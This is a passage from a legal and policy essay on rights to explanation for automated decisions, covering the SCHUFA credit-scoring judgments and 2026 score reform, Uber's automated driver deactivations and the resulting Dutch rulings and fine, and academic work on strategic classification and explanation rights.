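The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a company draws strongly on the score to decide whether to make a contract. The duty to explain such decisions can therefore fall on the agency that knows the formula. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a client briefing by Huertas from the law firm PwC Legal, adds that both SCHUFA and the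 company then need to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22.

But a refused customer still had to show that the score had been decisive, without access to the bank's files. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complains that German civil courts mostly kept their old position and found new arguments for it. She contrasts this with France, where private agencies may not collect such data about consumers.

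German courts have been cautious. For example, Munich's higher regional court (OLG München, 2025) saw no basis for a general order against automated scoring unless a claimant could point to specific faults in their own case. That is a reasonable answer to a demand that SCHUFA stop scoring altogether, since the CJEU had not banned scores, but people will struggle to identify faults in a calculation they cannot see.

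### What SCHUFA had told four claimants

The dispute that reached the Federal Court of Justice began with letters that SCHUFA sent to four people in 2023. Each letter listed the data SCHUFA held on the recipient and the scores it had passed to companies in the previous twelve months. Tables in the letters also showed a rating level, a probability of payment and the risk SCHUFA attached to each type of data (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The four wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores from the data. According to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), they complained that the procedure was opaque and SCHUFA's answers were inadequate.

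These letters gave people more information than a US credit notice does. A US notice lists only the main factors that counted against the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why they did. SCHUFA gave a risk rating for each type of data, but it left out the weights. Suppose the applicant's lender had told her that her income carried an average risk and her 3 years in the job a raised risk. She would probably conclude that she should stay in her job. That is sensible under her lender's rule, which gives two points for each year. But the lender could have sent the same ratings if each year were worth a tenth of a point, and then staying another two years would have gained her almost nothing.

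On 7 October 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered SCHUFA to give the four claimants more information. Hubrig describes the order as imposing an almost blanket duty to disclose how SCHUFA weighted its criteria. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the cases in June 2026 and decided them on 21 October.

### Why both sides could claim the judgments of October 2026

Press reports differed over who had won. The headline of Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, accurately described the ruling as a decision in favour of the data collectors. Two days later, Rijo's headline described it, also accurately, as the defeat of SCHUFA's blanket claim to secrecy.

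SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the court set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they had gone against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. It held that SCHUFA must explain a score in detail only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a company's refusal to make a contract. The Dresden court must now check this for each score that SCHUFA passed on. The claimants must also rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

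The judges doubted that the right to an explanation covers the base score. Their doubt follows from C-634/21, because SCHUFA calculated the score only for consumers and no company used it to make decisions. This is still awkward for consumers, who may have no right to an explanation of the score SCHUFA gave them as a general guide to their credit.

The court's reasons were much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret, and the 2023 letters were not enough. The same court had protected the weights, among other things, in 2014, but little of that protection seems to remain once someone has lost a contract because of a score. SCHUFA can still argue that particular details are secret, but since the CJEU's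 ruling in the Austrian phone case (C-203/22) it must show them to a court or authority.

The Dresden court must decide how much detail SCHUFA has to give, and its decision could affect whether people can find errors in their data. SCHUFA classes both date of birth and number of addresses as general data. If it told a woman only that general data made up a fifth of her score and had counted against her, she could not tell whether her age or her last two moves had lowered it. She can't change her age, but she might be able to show that one of the addresses was never hers.

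### Proving that the score was decisive

The court also made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) explains that people need to show only that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. If a bank fetches someone's score on Monday and refuses the loan on Tuesday, the applicant doesn't have to produce the bank's internal memos. SCHUFA can presumably still rebut this, for example with evidence that the bank refused because the applicant had no income.

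The Federal Court of Justice took a middle position between the courts in Nuremberg and Bayreuth, which had disagreed about the burden of proof. It named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers, but it still requires an actual unfavourable decision, as Austria's Supreme Administrative Court does.

The presumption therefore helps people who know that a company turned them down. It does much less for a customer who never sees the option to pay by invoice because a shop has hidden it. It also may not help a borrower who gets a loan at 18% and never learns that a better score would have lowered the rate to 9%.

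Hubrig objects that the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards. Someone who plans to buy a flat in two years and wants to know whether a new credit card would hurt her chances has to wait until a bank refuses her to find out.

The court's reading is defensible, because the GDPR ties its guaranteed explanation to automated decisions. But the regulation requires the explanation "at least in those cases", so it sets only a minimum. Hubrig's criticism is strong as an argument about what people need in order to plan. SCHUFA's new score partly meets that need, although nothing in the October judgments obliged SCHUFA to publish it.

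### Twelve criteria and a table of points

SCHUFA introduced the new score on 17 March 2026. According to Huertas, it replaces about 250 pieces of data with twelve criteria. People receive points for each criterion, and the points add up to a score of at most 999, where higher is better. They can look up their data and score for free in an online account, and can check the addition without knowing statistics.

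Of the twelve criteria in the SCHUFA score, payment defaults matter most. Someone with no recorded default gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. If a default is still unsettled, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

| Her payment record | Points for defaults | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 264 | 700 |
| Default settled two years ago | 152 | 588 |
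| Default settled one year ago | 135 | 571 |
| Default just settled | 100 | 536 |
| Default not yet settled | – | No score |

A default that she has just settled lowers her score by 164 points. She regains 35 of them in the first year and 17 in the second, which leaves her score 112 points lower than it would have been without the default. She presumably gets the rest back when SCHUFA deletes the entry. SCHUFA has shortened some of its storage periods, and now deletes data from public insolvency registers after six months instead of up to three years.

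The table gives her both kinds of explanation that lenders usually have to choose between. She can see that the default counts against her most, and what she would gain by settling it and waiting. She can use the table before she applies for anything. Her other criteria will also change over the two years, so if she would earn points for having held a credit card longer, she can add those to the total. With a full table, the applicant who changed jobs could also have seen beforehand that her years in the old job counted.

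The table doesn't show how many points a bank requires. Waiting two years will be enough if her bank accepts customers from 580 points, but not if it requires 600. Banks may also consider things that SCHUFA's score leaves out, such as her salary.

Accounts of the twelve criteria also differ. Defaults, the age of the oldest credit card and recent enquiries by companies appear both in Huertas's list and in the complaints that vzbv collected. Huertas also lists the consumer's own age but not time at the current address, although people complained to advice centres about losing points for moving home, and one man tried to get SCHUFA to correct the "age" of his address. For young people the difference matters less than it might seem, because a score that rewards long histories, such as fifteen years with a credit card, will favour older people even if it ignores date of birth.

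### Most companies still use the old scores

By SCHUFA's count, about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores had switched to the new score, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. Large customers presumably make the most decisions, so the new score is probably used in well under a quarter of decisions. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval first, so SCHUFA is allowing until the end of 2028 for the switch.

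Huertas welcomes the reform because consumers and companies now see the same score, but this is true only of companies that have switched. Until 2028 a woman can look up her 588 points, understand exactly where they come from, and still be turned down by a bank that used an industry score with a secret formula. As long as companies rely on the old scores, the October judgments give people their best chance of getting those scores explained. Hubrig likewise disputes the view that the judgments concern an outdated model and hardly matter.

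According to SCHUFA's published figures, 83% of people stayed in the same score class after the change, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, most commonly from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for everyone in its files, more than five million people dropped a class.

### Complaints about a score that people could look up

Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres across Germany recorded what people told them about the new score, and vzbv analysed the accounts. The centres had selected particularly striking cases, and vzbv warns that these cannot show how common such problems are. The cases still illustrate what can go wrong even when a company publishes its criteria.

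Many complaints came from people whose rating had dropped although their finances hadn't changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695. None of the criteria that Huertas lists measures savings. Another person moved up a class under the old system, then fell sharply under the new one a day later. Some people who asked SCHUFA for reasons got only a general description of the method, and one man who wrote in early April had heard nothing by early May.

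People could not follow the new score even though its points were published. They were mostly asking why their rating had changed, and they could not work that out from the points alone. To understand a fall from "excellent" to "acceptable", a person would need both the new formula and the old one, which SCHUFA has kept secret. SCHUFA correctly tells people not to compare the two scores, since 98.5% under the old system does not translate into 985 points, but this leaves the change in their rating unexplained.

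Correcting the data could be difficult too. SCHUFA told the man who disputed the age of his address to supply an official certificate of residence, which he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where it had got the date. Another man who asked for a review was told only that his score was correct and could not be changed. Publishing the points makes errors easier to spot, and the first man knew which entry to challenge, but it did not make SCHUFA correct the entry any faster.

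Other people understood the criteria but objected to them. They had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank, electricity supplier or phone company. They did not see why companies' enquiries should count against customers who had paid every bill. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances, and another suspected that rewarding people for keeping a credit card for fifteen years benefited only the banks. Some said they felt forced to consider their score when deciding whether to change provider or sign a contract.

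SCHUFA has responded to some of these criticisms. It now counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, and treats an enquiry that leads to a contract as a single event, so people lose fewer points than before for comparing several offers. It also says that the new score improves faster when people pay reliably, which may help the young. vzbv reports that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for switching providers.

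The last problem is harder than it looks because it partly results from data protection law, which may prevent an agency from using data about a contract indefinitely after the contract has ended. Suppose a man gives up a credit card he has held for fifteen years and takes a cheaper one. If SCHUFA has to disregard the old card, his oldest card is now a few weeks old, and his fifteen years of reliable payment no longer count. Counting an enquiry only once does not help him. He might well prefer SCHUFA to keep counting the old card, and SCHUFA could ask him. His consent would be more meaningful than that of a loan applicant who must answer questions to get any advice at all, as long as refusing left him no worse off than he is now.

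### Whether firms will always avoid full disclosure

Barocas and colleagues expected firms worried about trade secrets and gaming to limit how freely people can explore a model. SCHUFA has published its points for everyone to see, including its competitors, so nobody needs to work out how the score is calculated from its outputs. This is evidence against the prediction, though weaker than it first appears.

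SCHUFA describes its reform as voluntary, but it was under pressure, and Huertas notes that commentators think the CJEU's rulings made greater transparency practically unavoidable. SCHUFA built a much smaller model that was suitable for publication, rather than disclosing the complex one it already had, and continued to resist explaining the old scores in detail. This is still much as the 2020 paper expected firms to behave.

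SCHUFA also has less to lose than most lenders from publishing its points. A competitor that copied the table would still need data on 68 million people to score anyone. The score is hard to game because companies supply most of the data, and it is harder to persuade a bank to falsify the date a credit card was opened than to persuade a friend to falsify the date a job began. A lender whose only advantage is its formula, and whose applicants supply their own data, would have better reasons for secrecy.

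It is unclear how much accuracy the new score loses, if any. SCHUFA says that it still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. The evidence would be stronger if independent researchers could repeat those tests. Huertas advises financial firms to check whether twelve criteria are enough or whether they need extra data or models of their own. If many banks build their own models, much of the secrecy will move from the credit agency to the banks, and a customer who understands her SCHUFA score still won't know why a bank refused her.

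Even so, the new score is good evidence that the first two tensions in the 2020 paper can be avoided for at least some decisions. A woman who wants a better score can see every criterion and choose for herself how to improve it, so SCHUFA does not have to guess which route would suit her or ask about her health or her plans. The reform also cut the number of data items behind each score from about 250 to twelve, so in this case SCHUFA gave a fuller explanation while using less personal data.

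### Whether published rules can narrow people's choices

A different worry is that information can feel like a constraint, as it did for the well-informed people who felt forced to think about their score before switching provider.

Suppose a woman pays €80 a year for an old credit card, and replacing it with a free one would lower her score by 40 points. If the formula were secret, she would probably switch, save the €80 and never find out about the lost points. Now that the points are published, she may keep the expensive card in case she needs a loan.

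Some of this pressure existed before publication, because SCHUFA's older scores already drew on the number of people's addresses, their recent credit applications and the length of their credit history. People who moved often or changed cards may have had lower scores for years without knowing it. On the instrumental conception of autonomy, the woman with the old card has gained, because she can now decide whether 40 points are worth €80. She can also stop worrying about things that do not affect her score.

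A penalty that everyone knows about changes more behaviour than a hidden one. As Pamuk points out about explanations, an organisation that tells people how to get what they want can also change what they do. Dworkin's test for hidden influence does not cover this case, because SCHUFA's influence is open and would continue even if people noticed it. The objection is to what SCHUFA counts, which even a completely honest explanation would not change.

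Acting on a criterion does not always make someone a better payer. Settling a debt does, but staying in a flat to protect one's score leaves a person exactly as likely to pay the next bill as before. The tenant gives up a better flat or a better job in another city, and lenders gain nothing. If many people did the same, a long stay at one address would also become a worse sign of reliability, so SCHUFA has its own reason to be wary of such criteria.

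SCHUFA could reply that a criterion can predict well even if nobody ought to act on it, and that dropping it would mean more mistakes about other people. This is a fair point, though its strength depends on how much accuracy the criterion adds. The 22-year-old who told an advice centre that SCHUFA was treating his stage of life as a risk may belong to a group that is riskier on average. But he can now argue about it, whereas under the 2014 ruling he could not have known whether, or how heavily, his short history counted.

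Returning to secrecy would therefore be a poor remedy. It would relieve people of the pressure by hiding the penalty from them, but the penalty would still apply. Hiding it would also be paternalistic if SCHUFA did so for their sake. A better remedy is to restrict the facts that a score may use.

### The new section 37a

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, now deals with that question. Parliament passed it as part of a law implementing the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit. vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements on transparency, how easily people can understand a score, and the use of data. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

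Under C-634/21, a decisive credit score is an automated decision, so the agency that produces it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Agencies often have neither a contract with the person nor that person's explicit consent, and KSV1870 had neither in the Austrian energy case. A statutory basis therefore matters to them, because Article 22 also lets national law authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. A legislature can offer agencies this legal certainty and require limits on the data and better explanations in return.

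In June, five months before the section took effect, vzbv listed questions that it thought lawmakers still had to settle. It asked how people could find out what effect a score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract. The table of points does not show this, but a bank could fill much of the gap by stating, in one sentence, the score it requires. vzbv also asked how to stop agencies from penalising people for facts unrelated to payment, how to ensure the quality of data and models, and whether the new rules would reliably cover all external credit scores. If they do not, a company that dislikes the rules could buy its scores from an agency they don't cover.

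Its request for a hardship procedure, which would take individual circumstances into account, is the hardest to reconcile with privacy. A score that counts only the default might be unfair to someone who fell behind on payments during a serious illness. To correct this, a person at SCHUFA or the bank would have to learn about the illness and judge whether it excused the default. A published table requires neither the medical history nor the judgment, which is a large part of its appeal, but it gives the same 100 points to everyone who has just settled a default, whatever caused it. A hardship procedure could limit the intrusion by letting people choose whether to use it and barring the company from using what they disclose for anything else.

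## Uber's blocked drivers and secrecy against fraud

SCHUFA can publish its points partly because few people can fake the age of a credit card. A company looking for fraud has a better case for secrecy, because some of the people who ask for an explanation want to cheat again. Uber made this argument after blocking drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the argument did not justify telling drivers nothing, but it left room for companies to withhold some details.

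### What a cheat learns from an explanation

Suppose a ride-hailing company pays its drivers €5 whenever a passenger cancels late. Some drivers accept trips and never set off, so that passengers give up and cancel. The company's software therefore blocks anyone who collects more than ten of these fees in a day. One day a storm closes the airport, and the software blocks an honest driver who has collected 14.

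If the company tells him all this, he can point to the storm. But a cheat who gets the same letter learns to stop at ten and can tell others the number.

A driver who cheated knows what he did, so even a vague letter may show him which part of it the software detected. If he used three tricks and Uber tells him only about cancellations, he can open a new account and keep using the other two, harming passengers and honest drivers.

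This is a good reason to hide the limit of ten and the signals the software looks for, but a much weaker reason to hide the 14 fees. A guilty driver already knows about the fees, while an innocent one may need to hear about them to realise that the software has misread what he did that day or confused him with someone else.

### What Uber told four drivers

A group of drivers from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal took Uber and Ola, a similar service, to court in Amsterdam, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to the ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

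Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four of these drivers for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that Uber told only one of them what he was supposed to have done. It told the other three only that they had committed fraud and that the decision was final.

Uber said its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that employees then investigated each case. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two members of its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted in March 2021 that people had made these decisions, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of the software.

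Ola did worse than Uber in the District Court, which ordered it to explain the logic behind its automatic deductions from drivers' earnings. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal gave three judgments, one on the closed accounts, one on other requests to Uber for information and one on Ola. The court was not convinced by Uber's human reviewers, whose work it described as not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court's translation). The risk team worked in Kraków, and Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

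The court therefore treated three of the four closures as fully automated. The exception was the driver whom Uber had told about his alleged conduct. Uber had also interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

The judgments also covered software that matched drivers with passengers, set fares in advance and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three judgments, notes that the court granted most of the requests. Where a decision was fully automated, the company had to reveal the factors it had considered and their weights "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

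In the storm example, the company might use this kind of explanation to tell the driver that cancellations counted most, his location counted a little and his ratings did not count. It could presumably keep the limit of ten secret. The driver would then know what to contest, and a cheat would still have to guess the limit.

Uber argued that more information would help people get round its fraud checks and help its competitors. Dutch law lets a company refuse access to data where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because disclosing only part of the information would protect the companies' secrets well enough. BDK Advokati adds, as a second ground, that the exception Uber relied on limits only the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to information about automated decisions.

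The court found that Uber had failed to justify giving no explanation at all, which is the hardest position to defend. It did not find that explanations never help fraudsters. Since the CJEU's 2025 ruling in the Austrian phone case, a company that wants to withhold particular details must show them to a court or authority, so a dispute today would probably be about individual rules and thresholds.

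### The driver who had an interview

The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost his claim to information about the software. Metikoš objects to this part of the law, though he accepts that the GDPR's wording is unclear. He argues that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision and an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. He prefers the view of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated.

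This driver was better off than the other three in that he knew the accusation and had a chance to answer it. The same treatment would help the driver in the storm more than a list of weights. But an interviewer may rely heavily on a fraud score that the driver never sees. If that score is based on another man's trips, the driver could explain his own conduct perfectly and still not discover the mistake.

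The narrow rule also gives companies a reason to add people to the process, but a token reviewer is less likely to free them from the duty to explain, because the Court of Appeal requires evidence that people were really involved.

### An explanation of the wrong part

Uber did not comply fully with the judgment. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that it owed two of the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that Uber's explanation to the third driver was sufficient.

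*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the union ADCU, reports that Uber had sent the two drivers more information about a human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the factors or logic of the automated part. Uber still cited security and trade secrets. The union also reports that the judge suggested Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business makes money.

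She raised this only as a possibility, but a driver who receives no details cannot tell whether the secrecy protects passengers from cheats or the company's profits from scrutiny.

### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

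According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber's software, with no human involved, temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority has not published the total number of drivers affected, but The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

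Uber disagrees with the decision and the fine. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that the company now provides human reviews and lets drivers appeal. The European Data Protection Board confirms that the violations have stopped. It reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had appealed and that there was no final court decision.

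Fighting fraud can justify only part of what Uber did. An immediate automatic block may prevent losses if someone is cheating at that moment, and a company can't always wait for a person to look at the case. That justifies a short block followed by a prompt review, but not permanently removing a driver because passengers gave him low ratings. Hiding the rating a driver needs to keep working also prevents little fraud, and Uber could tell drivers that software makes such decisions without revealing how it detects cheating.

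Drivers are also challenging other automated decisions. In a collective action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* accuses Uber of unlawfully automating pay and the allocation of trips, and says that drivers cannot tell how their conduct affects their earnings. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are preliminary figures from the claimant. If a court accepts the claim, Uber will find it harder to use fraud as a reason for secrecy, because learning how Uber sets pay does not teach a driver how to fake a trip.

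### Which features people can fake

Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describe gaming as repeated moves and countermoves: people alter the features an organisation measures, and the organisation adjusts its rule. The effect of an explanation on this contest depends on how closely the measured feature is tied to what the organisation is trying to assess.

A driver can fake his location with an app that feeds false coordinates to his phone. If the company tells him that his location gave him away, he can buy a better app and cheat as much as before. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep such a signal secret.

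Cancellation fees are different, because collecting them is the fraud itself. A cheating driver who used to collect 30 a day and learns that the limit is ten will stop at ten. He still steals €50 a day, down from €150 before the software caught him. Publishing the limit has the drawback of letting him steal that much without being caught, but he has to cheat less to stay within it.

Some features improve only if the driver does better work. If passengers rate him honestly, he can raise his average rating by driving carefully and arriving on time, and telling him the average he needs gives him a reason to do so. He might also ask friends to book short trips and give him five stars. The company would still need to check for that, but it can publish the threshold and keep those checks secret.

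Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied such choices in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). In one of their examples, students can get better homework marks by studying or by copying, and the teacher decides how much homework and exams count toward the grade. Their model assumes that people know the scoring rule. They prove that if some reasonable rule can get people to put their effort where the designer wants it, a weighted sum can too.

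This weakens the claim that a rule has to be complicated or obscure to encourage honest effort. It is less useful to a company fighting organised fraud. If faking a trip always takes less effort than driving one, no choice of weights will make a cheat prefer to drive, so the company has to make faking harder or catch the cheat.

### When secrecy makes a company's own decisions worse

Secrecy can also increase a decision maker's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows this by comparing a published rule with one that people have to guess from other people's results.

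In the running example, suppose only people with a true score of at least 60 are good borrowers, and everyone can exaggerate their score by up to 5 points, for instance by getting an employer to backdate a start date. The lender knows this, so it raises its threshold to 65.

| Applicant's true score | Threshold of 65 published | Threshold secret, applicant guesses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | Can reach only 63, refused | Exaggerates to 60, refused |
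| 62 | Exaggerates to 65, approved | Sees no need to exaggerate, refused |
| 66 | Approved | Approved |

If the lender publishes the threshold, it makes no mistakes. If it keeps the threshold secret, it loses a good customer, the applicant with 62 points, without keeping out anyone who would otherwise have got through. An applicant with the same score and a friend at the lender might learn the real threshold and get the loan, so secrecy also favours people with connections.

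Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in errors the "price of opacity". They give a condition under which secrecy is certain to increase errors, and they found in experiments with loan data that hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming could make it less accurate. The result depends on the lender having already allowed for exaggeration. If it had left the threshold at 60, secrecy might well have stopped some people from faking their way to a loan.

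The example also relies on good borrowers lying, which nobody should encourage. Drivers can protect themselves honestly. A driver who knows that many cancellations look suspicious can photograph the pickup point each time he waits there. If the company sets a strict limit on cancellations because it assumes honest drivers will protect themselves this way, it will block innocent people who don't know about the limit.

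*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) examines the options between silence and full disclosure. In its model, people have a rough idea of the rule, and the decision maker can tell them something true but incomplete about it. The paper shows that this partial disclosure can make decisions more accurate, even though it also makes people better at manipulating their features.

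This research undermines the assumption that secrecy is automatically safer, but it doesn't prove that Uber would lose less money by explaining more. It is all theory and simulation, and none of it measured fraud on a ride-hailing platform. A company that wants to rely on secrecy could test the assumption by explaining a randomly chosen half of its temporary blocks in more detail, then comparing how often drivers in each half committed fraud again and how many mistaken blocks it had to reverse.

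### The passenger who complained

Suppose a passenger reports that her driver smelled of alcohol, and the company blocks him. He says he never drinks and wants to know who accused him, and when. She doesn't want him to find out, because he picked her up at her home.

The passenger's claim to privacy is stronger than the company's interest in keeping its fraud rules secret. She told the company what had happened so that it could protect other passengers. She may reasonably expect it to put the accusation to the driver, but not to give him her name and address. If passengers feared that it would, fewer would report dangerous drivers.

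The Amsterdam courts tried to protect passengers' privacy while still giving drivers some of the data. In 2021 the District Court ordered Uber to reveal drivers' ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers. Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information* notes that Ola also had to provide anonymised ratings. The court also allowed Uber to blur the start and end points of trips. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the drivers' supporters worried this could make it harder for workers to claim their employment rights.

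A driver can often tell which passenger gave a rating even when her name is removed. Suppose a driver's 99 ratings average 4.80, and after his next trip the average falls to 4.76. His ratings added up to 475 before the trip and 476 after it, so this passenger gave him one star. Uber could avoid this by updating the average only after every 20 ratings. He would still learn how passengers judge him and how close he is to being blocked.

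A serious complaint is harder to disguise because it has to describe something that happened. The table lists partial disclosures a company could make about the report of alcohol.

| What the company provides | What the driver can do with it | What he still can't contest |
|---|---|---|
| The category: "driving under the influence" | Deny it and offer to take a test | Any particular incident |
| The date | Show that he was ill, or that someone else was using his account | What happened on the trip, if he doesn't know which one it was |
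| The type of evidence: one passenger's report, with no video | Offer his own dashcam recording, or point out that nothing else supports the report | What the passenger said, and whether she had a reason to lie |
| A review by a person who reads the report and hears his side | Ask for specific checks, such as a comparison with other passengers' reports that evening | Whether the reviewer understood the report or weighed it fairly |

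Telling a driver the category of a complaint is nearly always safe. It rarely identifies the passenger unless the driver remembers an argument about that subject, and then he will probably guess who complained whatever the company tells him.

The date needs more care. If he makes 15 trips a day, five days a week, naming the week leaves 75 possible passengers, naming the day leaves 15, and giving the exact time leaves one. A company could start with the week and give the day if he has a specific reason to need it, such as a stay in hospital. Cancellation fees don't raise this problem, because the company can give him the date and the number of fees without revealing anything about who cancelled.

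If the company adds one detail to what it tells a blocked driver, the type of evidence is probably the most useful relative to the risk of disclosing it. The driver would learn what sort of reply could help without seeing the passenger's words. The detail needs limits when the company suspects fraud, because telling a cheat "your phone reported a false location" would alert him to a signal he can fake. The company could say that the evidence came from location data and leave out how it recognised the false coordinates.

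Human review protects the passenger best, because the reviewer can see everything without the driver seeing it. It also leaves the driver most dependent on the reviewer's care. The reviewer may work for the company, and a driver who doesn't know that the passenger reported him on the wrong street can't ask the reviewer to check the route. The first three disclosures make the review more useful because they give the driver something to respond to.

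Together, these measures are enough for a temporary block, but they are a poor basis for permanently ending a driver's livelihood if the case rests on one report he has never read. In that case, the company should put the driver's answers to the passenger, look for other evidence, or let an independent person acting for the driver read the report in confidence. If it can do none of these, protecting the passenger's identity has left the driver unable to defend himself, and the company should not treat the accusation as proved.

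Trade secrets deserve less protection than the passenger does, because a company can change a leaked fraud rule, at some expense, but a passenger can't easily change where she lives. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since ruled in the case of a user of the social network X who learned from other people that X had restricted his account after a post. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that trade secrets are "no carte blanche" for refusing access.

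## Proposals to bind those who explain

Courts in Amsterdam and Luxembourg have ruled that a company can't cite secrecy to avoid giving any explanation. But a company that gives one still chooses what to say, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to restrict that choice. How much the law should restrict it depends on what companies owe the people they refuse.

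### The dispute over a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may do, justified if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden is tolerable. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests inside an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected. Secret rules at a golf club do little harm because people can leave, but hardly anyone can do without credit or work. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions people can't avoid are legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves in them.

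Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why evidence of unfairness is not enough. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Someone with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would probably not have realised there was anything to complain about. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision makers to state the rule they applied and explain why it is appropriate.

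She does not want them to tailor explanations to each person, because they would have to collect too much data about people's lives. A general description of the rule is often enough. Australia's government, for example, used software that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. The software averages his income to $1,000 a fortnight, so it treats the benefits he received while out of work as overpaid. Once campaigners have publicised the method, he can correct the mistake without an explanation of his own case.

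A general rule would also have helped the applicant in the running example. If she had known that a year in her job counts as much as $2,000, she would not have given up three years for a $5,000 raise. But whoever writes a short description of a model with hundreds of features must still choose what to include. Vredenburgh accepts that such a description may be somewhat inaccurate, and that the right to explanation must sometimes rule out opaque systems, when the stakes are high and people would otherwise have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

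Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right, because an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to achieve what supporters of the right want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. They also think supporters unfairly demand more justification for automated decisions than in similar areas of policy.

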